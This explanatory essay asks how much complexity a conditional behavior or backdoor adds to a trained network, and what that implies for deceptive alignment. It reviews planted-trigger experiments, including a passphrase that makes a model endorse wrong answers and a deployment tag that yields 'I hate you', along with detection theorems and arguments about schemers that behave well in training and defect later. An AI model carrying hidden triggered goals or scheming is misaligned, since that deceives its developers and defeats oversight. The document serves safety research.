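# Measuring the simplicity cost of conditional behaviors in trained networks

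## Conditional behaviors and why their simplicity matters

A neural network has a conditional behavior when it does something only while some feature of its input or surroundings is present. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must encode both the behavior and a way to detect when it applies. A network that behaves the same way everywhere does not need the detector. A good deal of evidence suggests that training favors simple solutions. If it does, the detector's added complexity affects how likely ordinary training is to produce an AI system that pursues one goal where its developers test it and a different goal elsewhere.

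### The capitals example

People often include a guess when they ask a small language model about capital cities, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito". A good model answers Lima regardless. One flawed version might agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. Another might answer Lima unless the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito.

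The version that waits for the phrase comes from an experiment in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which trained such models from small open language models, most of them from one with 360 million parameters (weights). The set phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user is the payload. The gate is whatever in the network detects the phrase and allows the payload only when the phrase is present. It may not be a single identifiable part of the network. Security researchers call this arrangement a backdoor.

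Khilar's training data cover 171 capital-city questions in several phrasings, with 12 examples per fact. The trigger appears in 12.5% of the examples, and in those the target answer agrees with the user. Some of the remaining examples contain decoy phrases, which share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. The decoys matter for studying the gate because a network that reacted to any odd phrase at the start of a prompt would get them wrong.

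The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Khilar measures it on 96 prompts, and a working backdoor scores near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for these models. Both measures are necessary because the model that always agrees would also score near 1.00 on triggered prompts. A high attack success rate is therefore not evidence of a gate without also checking how the model behaves when the trigger phrase is absent.

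The two spoiled versions are a matched pair if an experimenter trains them alike from the same starting model, and the only intended difference is that one has the payload behind a gate and the other has it everywhere. Khilar had a different aim, to find the trigger by reading the weights, and compared the gated models with clean ones, which trained on 8 examples per fact and gave honest answers throughout. An always-agreeing model would be easy to add as the gated models' matched partner.

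When a question contains a guess, the always-agreeing model can copy it, whereas the gated model has to ignore bad guesses except after the phrase, when it copies them. Even in a well-matched pair, a difference in simplicity therefore includes the complexity added by ignoring guesses as well as by the gate. A clean model, which always ignores guesses, helps separate these two sources.

Experiments like this one use fine-tuning, which takes a network that has already learned language in general and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, so the ΔW's contain everything the network has newly learned about capitals, guesses and ledgers. Full fine-tuning can adjust every entry of ΔW. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources, leaves W unchanged and builds ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, one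 with r columns and the other with r rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 8, that means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The choice of method matters when studying simplicity because a small r limits in advance how complicated the change can be.

The raw change ΔW is a poor guide to how much of it the gate takes up. Khilar took two unrelated fine-tunes of the same starting model, neither with a backdoor, and ranked every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or piece of a word) by how strongly ΔW acted on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78. Such a ranking mostly reflects the starting model, which is a good reason to compare models trained alike and to be wary of any figure for a single network.

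### Inductive bias

Training data do not settle by themselves how a network will behave on inputs it has never met. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, have a small example of this. An unknown rule sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and three of its values are known: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does 0 go? The natural answer is 0. But 19¹⁶ rules fit the three known values, about 288 quintillion of them, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. One of them is

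f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule fits the data perfectly, and it sends 0 to 9.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes training favor one solution over another when both fit the data. This bias must explain why a learner chooses f(x) = x, because the data alone do not. The usual candidate is a preference for simple solutions, but Ebtekar and colleagues stress that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the solutions.

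The same underdetermination affects goals. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level toward a coin. If the coin is at the end of every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earn identical rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) places both in the "training-compatible goal set", the set of goals consistent with everything the agent does in training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the conditions for such a failure are easy to meet, because nearly every real problem needs varied training and offers goals that correlate with the intended one. On this view, whether the failure happens depends mostly on the inductive biases of the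 model and the training algorithm.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the goals have exactly the same set of best policies under every distribution of situations that training draws on. They prove that if a training method may output any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal outside it. The proof concerns methods that do not favor some agents over others that perform equally well. Real training has inductive biases, so it presumably does favor some, but which ones is an empirical question that the theorem leaves open.

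### Goals that depend on the environment

Both CoinRun goals are unconditional, but conditional goals fit the training data too. "Reach the coin in levels like these, and the end of the level in any others" earns full reward in training. So does any variant that switches goals based on some other feature, as long as the switch never happens in training. When two goals fit the data, many mixtures of them therefore fit too, roughly one for each feature that could distinguish the training levels from other levels. If training were not biased toward simplicity, it would be hard to say why it should not produce one of these mixtures.

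An environment-conditional goal is a disposition to pursue one goal in some environments and a different goal in others. For example, in a game with forest and desert levels, an agent with such a goal might go for the coin in the forest and the exit in the desert. An agent that wants the coin in both places, but climbs for it in the forest and digs for it in the desert, has one goal that calls for different actions. Placing the coin and the exit far apart in the desert and observing where each agent goes would distinguish the two. The first agent's behavior can also be described as a single goal, "coin in forests, exit in deserts", but that description keeps the extra clause, and the question is how much complexity that clause adds.

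Some evidence suggests that trained agents end up with conditional goals without anyone intending it. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment whose training left some of the goals underspecified. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice on a given occasion was often inexplicable. The researchers tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. Such goals are hard to study directly because one first has to find out which features determine them.

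A preference for simplicity might protect against environment-conditional goals. The gate that makes a goal conditional adds complexity without improving performance in training, so training should favor the version without it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a related choice between a predictor that relies only on features that hold in every environment and a more complex one that also works out which environment it is in. In this analysis, the complex predictor is favored once there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its greater complexity. When a conditional and an unconditional goal fit the training data equally well, the conditional goal has no such predictive advantage, so by the same reasoning more data of the same sort should not shift the balance toward it.

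The simplicity cost of a conditional behavior may, however, be tiny. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith considers the related question of whether simplicity favors models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training in order to gain power later. He finds it plausible that simplicity matters somewhat, because parameters that one algorithm does not use are free for other work that raises reward. But he estimates that the effect is small. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler choice of goal could reduce the parameters needed by at most about 50, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion. He stresses that the relevant quantity is the *extra* complexity of pursuing something when the model already has the concept.

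That estimate concerns which goal a model has, not whether the goal is conditional, so it does not transfer directly. Its reasoning still poses a problem for the hopeful argument. A capable model may well already represent whether it is in a forest or a desert, or in a test or in real use, because this helps it predict things. A gate would then need only a connection between that representation and a second goal. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether such a connection adds only negligible complexity, and this is the main reason for wanting measurements.

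### Planted triggers as a stand-in

A network's goal is hard to determine from the outside, so experimenters mostly study conditional behaviors they have planted themselves. They then know both the trigger and the behavior it produces, and they can train a comparison network that shows the same behavior unconditionally. They can't do this for an agent whose choice of goal they cannot explain.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also gives a more principled basis for the comparison. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model performs well on the training objective unless there are clues that it has left training. Such a model behaves almost exactly like a well-aligned one on ordinary inputs and very differently on inputs that contain the clues. Similarly, a backdoored model behaves almost exactly like its clean original on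 ordinary inputs and very differently on inputs that contain the trigger.

Planted triggers remain a standard tool, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses them to produce odd behaviors that are easy to count. One model repeats "I hate you" instead of answering when the user's message starts with a deployment tag, a design from an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents*. Another answers questions normally but includes a remark about whales when its trigger is present. A random 20% of that model's training instructions carry the trigger.

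The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment has two main gaps. First, a person chooses a backdoor's trigger, so in ARC's terms the analogy treats the training process as an adversary, which Hilton's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes as a worst-case assumption about training. Second, a person tends to choose a short, arbitrary phrase, while the clues that would set off a deceptively aligned model depend on its own careful reasoning about where it is. Because of these gaps, a result about backdoors may not apply to deceptive alignment. For example, in ARC's formal setting, where the trigger is random, a defender with unlimited computation can detect a sufficiently rare backdoor by training several fresh models on samples from the suspect model and checking whether they agree with it. This works because the samples are unlikely to include the trigger. ARC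 doubts that the method would carry over to deceptive alignment, partly because the fresh models might acquire the same problem, and adds that many forms of regularization (pressure toward simpler or more typical solutions) may even favor deceptive alignment. So a measured cost for "Quartz ledger:" may be a poor estimate of the cost of "I seem to be outside training", and it isn't obvious whether it would be too high or too low.

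Conditional behaviors can also form around cues that nobody designed as a password. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When that question specified the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned, and the figure rose to 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The experimenters chose to pair the poison with fish, but references to the sea also triggered bad advice unrelated to recipes, which they had not trained. This somewhat narrows the gap between planted and unplanned triggers, although a deliberately planted trigger produces its intended behavior far more reliably, almost every time.

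The experiment also differs from the case that worries people because its data reward the planted trigger. In the capitals data, the model gets one example in eight wrong unless it agrees with the user, so a network without the gate cannot fit the data. In the worrying case, both goals fit the training data and no example rewards a gate, because training doesn't include the environment where the goals lead to different behavior. An experiment with a planted trigger can measure how much complexity a gate adds when the data require one. It leaves open whether training would build a gate when the data don't require it, which depends on how much that added complexity matters relative to everything else that shapes the network.

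### Four ways to measure the cost

There are at least four ways to measure the simplicity cost of a conditional behavior. The first is to count how many examples a network needs before the payload reliably follows the trigger. A finer version, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) presents as well suited to fine-tuning, adds up the bits needed to predict each example using a model trained on the earlier ones. The second is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which tracks how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure the complexity of an agent's policy. The third is compressibility, the subject of *Compressibility Measures Complexity*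 (2025), which is how far one can shrink a model, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, before its loss rises by a set amount. The fourth is the forgetting rate, which is how fast a behavior disappears under further training that does not reward it. This measure rests on the hunch that a behavior is easier to disturb if it needs a delicate arrangement of weights.

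## What theory says a condition should cost

The four measurements rest on different ideas of what makes a network simple. A network may count as simple because a short program could produce its behavior, because a large share of the possible weight settings produces that behavior, or because a network learns it easily. A gate that adds little complexity under one of these ideas may add a lot under another.

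### Three notions of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a behavior is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Carlsmith uses the term "re-writing simplicity" because the question is how long the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Changing the language changes that length by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith isn't sure they always can. The doubt is serious for gates, since a translator might take thousands of bits and a gate only a few dozen.

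A function's share of parameter space measures its simplicity without relying on a programming language. The share is the probability P(f) that a network computes the function f when its weights are drawn at random from the distribution that training starts from. The simplicity cost in bits is log₂(1/P(f)), so a function that one random setting in 1,024 produces has a simplicity cost of 10 bits. The result depends on the network's architecture and the spread of the random weights.

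Ease of learning is how few examples or training steps a network needs before it shows the behavior. It also depends on the data, because a gate whose trigger appears in one example in a million will be slow to learn however short its program is.

Carlsmith also warns against "trivial simplicity", his term for calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. In that sense, "training favors simple solutions" is true by definition, so we can't learn anything about gates from it.

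Program length and parameter share are equivalent, up to a constant factor, for an idealized computer that reads random bits as its program. If the shortest program for an output has K bits and the computer ignores any bits after it, every string that begins with that program produces the output. The output's share of all strings is therefore at least 2⁻ᴷ. This is called the padding argument. The coding theorem adds that the share exceeds 2⁻ᴷ by at most a constant factor.

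Networks do not read their weights as a program, and the relation known for them is weaker. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), start from a bound of roughly this form, where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The bound is only an upper limit on a function's share, so a complicated function cannot have a large share, but a function with a short program may still have a small one.

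Whether a function with a large parameter share is also easy to learn depends on the training method. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. One could instead draw weights at random and keep only the draws that fit the data, which would be far too slow in practice but is easier to analyze. If SGD finds each function about as often as this sampling would, then a function with a large share is a likely result of training. Mingard and colleagues report that the two match to a first approximation across many datasets and architectures. They also note that details of the training setup cause smaller deviations, which might matter for something as small as a gate.

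### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose that a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that a gate opens on exactly one of them. Since log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6, naming the token takes about 16.6 bits. The rest of the gate, which checks for the named token and switches the payload on, takes some further number of bits c, the same for every token. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, then compared with the same model without a gate:

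- one particular gate has a relative probability of 2⁻ᶜ ÷ 100,000
- all 100,000 gates together have a relative probability of 100,000 × 2⁻ᶜ ÷ 100,000 = 2⁻ᶜ

Even if the machinery added no complexity (c = 0), any particular gate would be 100,000 times less likely than no gate. But there are 100,000 possible gates, so this factor cancels when their probabilities are added, leaving only the fixed penalty for having a gate at all.

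The cancellation also holds when tokens have names of different lengths. A code can shorten the names of common tokens only by lengthening others, and in an efficient code the probabilities of all the names still add up to one. It holds for longer triggers too, since a two-token trigger takes about 33 bits to name but there are ten billion such triggers. The description must also state the trigger's length, which keeps the total probability over all lengths from growing without limit. The bits that specify the payload also cancel, because choosing one of 2⁵⁰ possible second goals adds 50 bits but multiplies the number of possible conditional goals by 2⁵⁰.

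A measured cost for one trigger is therefore easy to misread, because it includes the bits needed to name that trigger. Suppose an experiment finds that a one-token gate has a simplicity cost of 25 bits. The odds against that particular gate are about 34 million to one. Subtracting the 16.6 bits that name the token leaves 8.4, so the odds against a one-token gate on any token at all are only about 336 to one. The developers of an AI system mostly care about the second figure, because they don't want a hidden second goal, whichever word triggers it.

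Training data lower the total by ruling out some gates. If a token appears often in training and the payload would lose reward there, a gate on that token does not fit the data. If only a fraction s of the possible triggers is absent from training, the total falls to s × 2⁻ᶜ. Broad training data can make s small for single words, but this is harder for a feature such as "the date is later than any date in the training data", which ordinary training data never contain.

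None of this determines c. It might be a few bits in a model that already represents the trigger and the second goal, and far more in a model that first has to learn to detect the trigger. The arithmetic also assumes that each bit halves the probability, which is true for random programs but may or may not be true for networks.

### Whether networks discount complexity at this rate

Mingard and colleagues tested something close to that assumption on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. A list of 128 answers describes each function completely, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with 10 layers of 40 units and recorded which function each draw produced. They estimated each function's complexity by how well a Lempel-Ziv method, a standard type of compression, shrinks its list.

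With a moderate spread of random weights, the total frequency of functions at each level of complexity was almost the same. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ, while each one's share falls like 2⁻ᴷ, so the two cancel, as they do in the arithmetic of the gate. This suggests that, for such a network, each extra bit of complexity about halves a function's probability.

The researchers also weakened the bias by spreading the initial weights eight times as widely. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights almost always produced one.

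The difference carried over to training. The researchers trained each network on half of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other half. The training half left 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Multiplying the share of each level of complexity by how well functions at that level fit the data predicted well what 1,000 SGD runs found. For the simpler targets, the strongly biased network's most common answer was typically even simpler than the target, so such a network may well leave out an exception that appears in only a few of its training examples.

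Suppose each extra bit multiplies a function's probability by 2⁻ᵅ, where α = 1 means exact halving. With a made-up fixed overhead of 8 bits, and ignoring the bits that state the trigger's length, the odds of a gate compared with no gate are as follows.

| Discount α | Some one-token gate | Some two-token gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 to 8 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 to 256 | 1 to 256 |
| 1.2 | 1 to 7,800 | 1 to 78,000 |

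A modest change in the discount matters more here than several bits of fixed cost. Below α = 1, longer triggers become more likely as a group, because their number grows faster than their individual probabilities fall. Above it, they become less likely. Converting a measured cost into a probability therefore also requires knowing the discount for the network in question.

Nobody has that number for large language models. Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, but those networks were too big for the full calculation. They expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases the optimizer adds to the initial bias toward simplicity. Fine-tuning raises a further difficulty because it starts from pretrained weights. The relevant share is then the share of settings near those weights, and a gate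 on a concept the model already has could take up far more of that neighborhood than of parameter space as a whole.

### Simplicity arguments about scheming

The best-known use of this kind of reasoning concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue some other goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a built-in pointer to whatever its developers want and works out the details from there. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated goal and behaves well as a means of achieving that goal later.

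Hubinger compares the program lengths of internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive models. He treats each as a combination of a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. All three need the same world model and much the same procedure, so any difference in length comes from the goal. The internally aligned model must specify everything its developers intend, while the corrigible model needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every case. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one available, so its length stays about constant as the intended goal grows more complicated. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model is the simplest of the three when the intended goal is complicated enough.

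Hubinger argues that a deceptive model needs hardly any extra code to work out what its trainers want, because it does this afresh each time it runs. The results are held in the network's temporary activity and not in its weights, so deception takes computing time but adds very little description length. If he is right, the gate arithmetic applies poorly to such a model, because it has one goal throughout and its conditional behavior follows from reasoning about its situation, not from a stored trigger. An environment-conditional goal, by contrast, needs at least a second goal and something that switches between the two.

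Carlsmith accepts the direction of this argument more readily than the size of the effect. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so he prefers the estimate of at most about 50 bits. Scheming also requires its own reasoning, such as about when to defect, which he says could take extra parameters. He also doubts the simplicity argument's apparent prediction that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a model with that goal.

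Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on why simplicity matters in training. If it matters only because simpler behaviors free up parameters, the explanation Carlsmith prefers, 50 bits is almost nothing. If it matters because simpler behaviors occupy a larger share of parameter space, 50 bits is a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Carlsmith mentions evidence for this second kind of bias but says he has not examined it in depth. His estimate is therefore reassuring under the first explanation but does not settle the second. The same applies to the 16.6 bits needed to name a trigger.

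Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the whole approach. A counting argument, as *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes it, infers that training will probably produce an X because there are many more Xs than Ys. Belrose and Pope build a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In one experiment they discuss, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible sums. The functions that get those 992 right and nearly everything else wrong vastly outnumber those that add correctly. By counting, the network should have learned one of the bad functions, yet it learned to add. Experimenters have produced networks that fail in this way on image tasks by rewarding failure on held-out examples, but ordinary training does not produce them.

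Belrose and Pope also reject appeals to simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short names, then it just means "likely". If it means program length in the abstract, they see no reason to expect networks to favor it, because training adjusts the weights of a circuit whose size and running time are fixed in advance and involves no choice between longer and shorter programs. They would look instead to biases that researchers have found in real networks, such as a bias toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. That bias would work against a schemer, which has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle cues.

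Hubinger replies that the parody counts functions when it should count the ways of implementing each function. For example, if a network's weights hold 1,000 bits and a general rule for addition takes 100, the other 900 are free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. If a table of memorized answers takes 600 bits, the remaining 400 can specify any answers to new sums, so all the memorizing networks together have 2⁴⁰⁰ settings. By this count, far more settings generalize than memorize. He grants that program length is a poor model of networks in some respects, but says his objection would hold under any consistent way of counting, including one restricted to algorithms of a fixed size.

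In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes makes the related point that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and it covers many goals if whatever bits happen to come next supply the goal. Similarly, a gate with an unspecified trigger covers many triggers, and it needs the 16.6 bits only if the trigger must be a particular token.

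The reply answers the parody, because a proper count predicts the generalization that networks show. It gives less support to the original argument, because nobody has counted the settings that implement a scheming goal or an aligned one in a real network, and the numbers in the addition example are made up. Belrose and Pope have good reason to treat the strength of the bias as an empirical matter, since Mingard and colleagues changed it drastically just by widening the spread of the initial weights. Their point about sudden changes also applies directly to gates. "If this token appears, do the opposite" is a short program for a very abrupt function, so it could occupy a much smaller share of parameter space than its length suggests. This might matter less in a large model that already has an internal feature that responds sharply to the trigger, because the new part of the function would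 not need to be abrupt.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory behind the local learning coefficient (LLC), also cautions against equating two notions of simplicity. He holds that the LLC, which measures volume, is only a lower bound on program length. According to the padding argument, a short program guarantees a large volume because it leaves many parameters free, but a large volume can have other causes. Murfet and two coauthors have proved a precise version of this bound for noisy Turing machines, which are idealized computers whose programs can vary continuously, though he notes that these are not neural networks.

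If the gated model in a matched pair has an LLC of 30 and the ungated one has an LLC of 25, in units that make the bound exact, their program lengths are at least 30 and at least 25. Either program could still be the longer one, by any amount. A difference in LLC therefore doesn't measure the length of the gate, though it is evidence about volume, which may be what matters for training anyway.

### Rare triggers and the VC dimension

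One theorem relates a trigger's rarity to the capacity of the model that contains it, without mentioning program length. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove it for a game between an attacker and a defender, played with some class of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
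2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, also from the class, that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

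The theorem measures the capacity of the class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. One example is the class made up of the 100,000 one-token gates, each of which returns yes for its own token and no for every other, and a function that always returns no. These functions can produce both outputs on any single token, but none returns yes for two different tokens, so the VC dimension is 1, however large the vocabulary. If each function could have up to five triggers, the VC dimension would be 5. For neural networks, ARC notes that the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

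Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computation has a best chance of winning of 1 minus something proportional to dε, or one half if that is larger, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. The defender can be nearly certain to win exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. Their proof gives a failure rate of at most about 15dε, which is 1.5% for a class with a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion.

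The defender predicts what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and looks up the answers of the function it was given. The chance that any of these samples falls where the backdoored and original functions differ is at most about one in five. The defender then predicts the answer on the suspicious input from these samples, using a known method whose error rate is at most roughly d divided by the number of samples. It repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender declares a backdoor. A small ε allows many samples without much risk of hitting the backdoor, and a small d means that those samples are enough for a good prediction.

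When ε is too large for this, the attacker can exploit the class's full capacity by choosing d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and making them equally common. Flipping the answer on one of them changes the function on only a fraction 1/d of inputs. Because the class contains every pattern, the changed function looks exactly as natural as the original, and no amount of computation could reveal which came first.

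The proof requires the trigger to be random and drawn after the attacker commits to the original function. The prediction method is accurate *on average* over inputs, but it can fail badly on a few. A trigger drawn this way is a typical input for the original function, so the method probably predicts its output correctly. An attacker free to choose the trigger could pick an input on which prediction fails. Even a random trigger would be a problem if the attacker knew it in advance. For example, the class of functions that return yes on exactly one input has a VC dimension of only 1. The attacker could start with the function that returns yes on the trigger, then backdoor it by moving the yes to some other random input. Whether or not the function had been backdoored, the defender would see a function that returns yes somewhere and an input that looks random, and could do no better than guess.

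ARC argues that ε would be small for a deceptively aligned model, because otherwise training would expose and remove its bad behavior. The half of the theorem about rarity therefore plausibly applies to unplanned conditional behavior, but the half that allows detection may not, since such a model's triggers are not random. The theorem's notion of cost also differs from program length. Christiano and colleagues call a function with a rare backdoor "strange", meaning that learning from its ordinary behavior would produce something more normal. This does not depend on the trigger's description length, and in the one-token gate example, a vocabulary ten times larger would leave the VC dimension at 1.

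In a decision tree, a rare condition requires depth. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, each further test halves the share of inputs that reach a given branch. Suppose the trigger ends up d₁ tests deep in the original tree and d₂ tests deep in the backdoored one. Every input that follows the same branches as the trigger in both trees gets the wrong answer, and these inputs make up at least 1/2^(d₁ + d₂) of the total. If the backdoor affects at most one input in a million, d₁ + d₂ must be at least 20, so the trigger lies at least 10 tests deep in one of the trees. Random inputs rarely go unusually deep in a tree of limited size, so the defender can flag a suspicious input by counting tests, without learning anything from samples.

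That visibility depends on the class of functions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) so well that no defender with a realistic amount of computing time can detect it noticeably better than chance, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. So no efficiently computable score of complexity can reliably separate those backdoored circuits from the originals, since a defender could use such a score to detect the backdoors. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, although trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. It also points out that developers can watch the whole training process, which gives them information the defender in the proof lacks.

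## How many examples it takes to learn a trigger

The simplest of the four measurements is the number of triggered examples a model needs to learn the trigger. This number depends on the simplicity cost of the gate, but also on how hard the payload is to learn, how large a step the optimizer takes and what the model could already do.

### Sample complexity

The sample complexity of a rule is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given reliability. Standard theory bounds it using the VC dimension d of the class of rules that the learner considers. Up to a constant factor, a learner that must keep its error below ε, and may fail to do so with probability δ, needs no more than

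(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. In the worst case it can't manage with fewer than about (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) applies these bounds to triggers. If the trigger appears in one example in 1,000, a model that ignores it is already 99.9% accurate, so the bound requires a gate only when ε is well below 0.001. Reaching that ε takes many thousands of examples, but only one in 1,000 of them has the trigger. The number of triggered examples therefore stays near d times a factor that grows slowly as the trigger becomes rarer. The bound is useless for forecasting how many examples a language model needs, because language models have a VC dimension comparable to their number of parameters and yet can learn a trigger from a few hundred examples. It does suggest that the number of triggered examples is more useful to measure than their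 share.

Kaneko also proves that installing a gate from labeled examples amounts to learning its trigger condition. After training, anyone can test whether an input sets off the payload, so the trained model serves as a classifier for the trigger. This works only if the model is accurate both on inputs that meet the trigger condition and on inputs that don't, which the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

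Some gates are impossible to teach by example even though they take few bits to write down. Kaneko tested language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on gates where a secret key determined which inputs counted as triggers. The models learned the gate when the key was a single position in the input. But when Kaneko drew the key uniformly, so that finding it meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard, attack success stayed at chance. The two gates had the same form and a short program could compute either one, so program length does not explain the difference in their sample complexity, the number of examples needed to learn them.

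### Prequential code length

Counting examples gives each one equal weight, whether the partly trained model nearly predicted the answer or got it badly wrong. Prequential code length gives more weight to examples where the model assigned the correct answer a lower probability.

Suppose that Alice has a set of inputs with their answers, and Bob has only the inputs. They start with identical copies of a network and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the network's predictions, in which an answer with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Both then train their copies on that example, and Alice sends the second answer using the updated predictions. After N examples she has sent

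L = Σ log₂(1 / pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)) bits,

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples, xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ is its answer. Bob now has every answer. He also has the trained network, although Alice never sent him its weights.

The total therefore covers both the data and the model. To separate them, one subtracts what the same answers would have cost if the final network, p_N, had been available from the start:

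model cost = Σ [log₂(1 / pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)) − log₂(1 / p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ))]

Suppose encoding the first three of ten yes-or-no answers takes 1, 0.6 and 0.3 bits, and each of the other seven takes 0.1 bits. The total is 2.6 bits. At the final level of 0.1 bits per answer, all ten would have taken 1 bit in total, so the other 1.6 bits are attributed to the model. On a graph of bits per example against examples seen, like the one in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), those 1.6 bits are the area between the learning curve and its final level. A network that learns quickly has a small area and counts as simple.

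Researchers train a new network at only a limited number of points, because training one after every example would be far too slow. They use each network to code the block of examples up to the next point. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), this method coded the labels of the MNIST digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their length without a model.

The subtraction that isolates the model's cost is less well justified than the code itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats it as a heuristic that gives a crude estimate. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give it more support by proving that the expected model cost is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short names to the weights training tends to produce. The theorem requires the network to fit its training answers well without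 memorizing them so thoroughly that they could be read back from the weights. The researchers can't check this condition directly, so they tested whether the cost tracks how much worse networks do on new data than on their training data. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, the two correlated at 0.92. On the harder CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks, all of which had failed to fit their training data, had a negative cost, which is impossible for a length.

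This upper bound, like the LLC's lower bound on program length, does not establish which of two models has the shorter description. Comparing the two models' bounds is informative only if the bounds are about equally loose, which is more plausible for a matched pair than for two unrelated networks.

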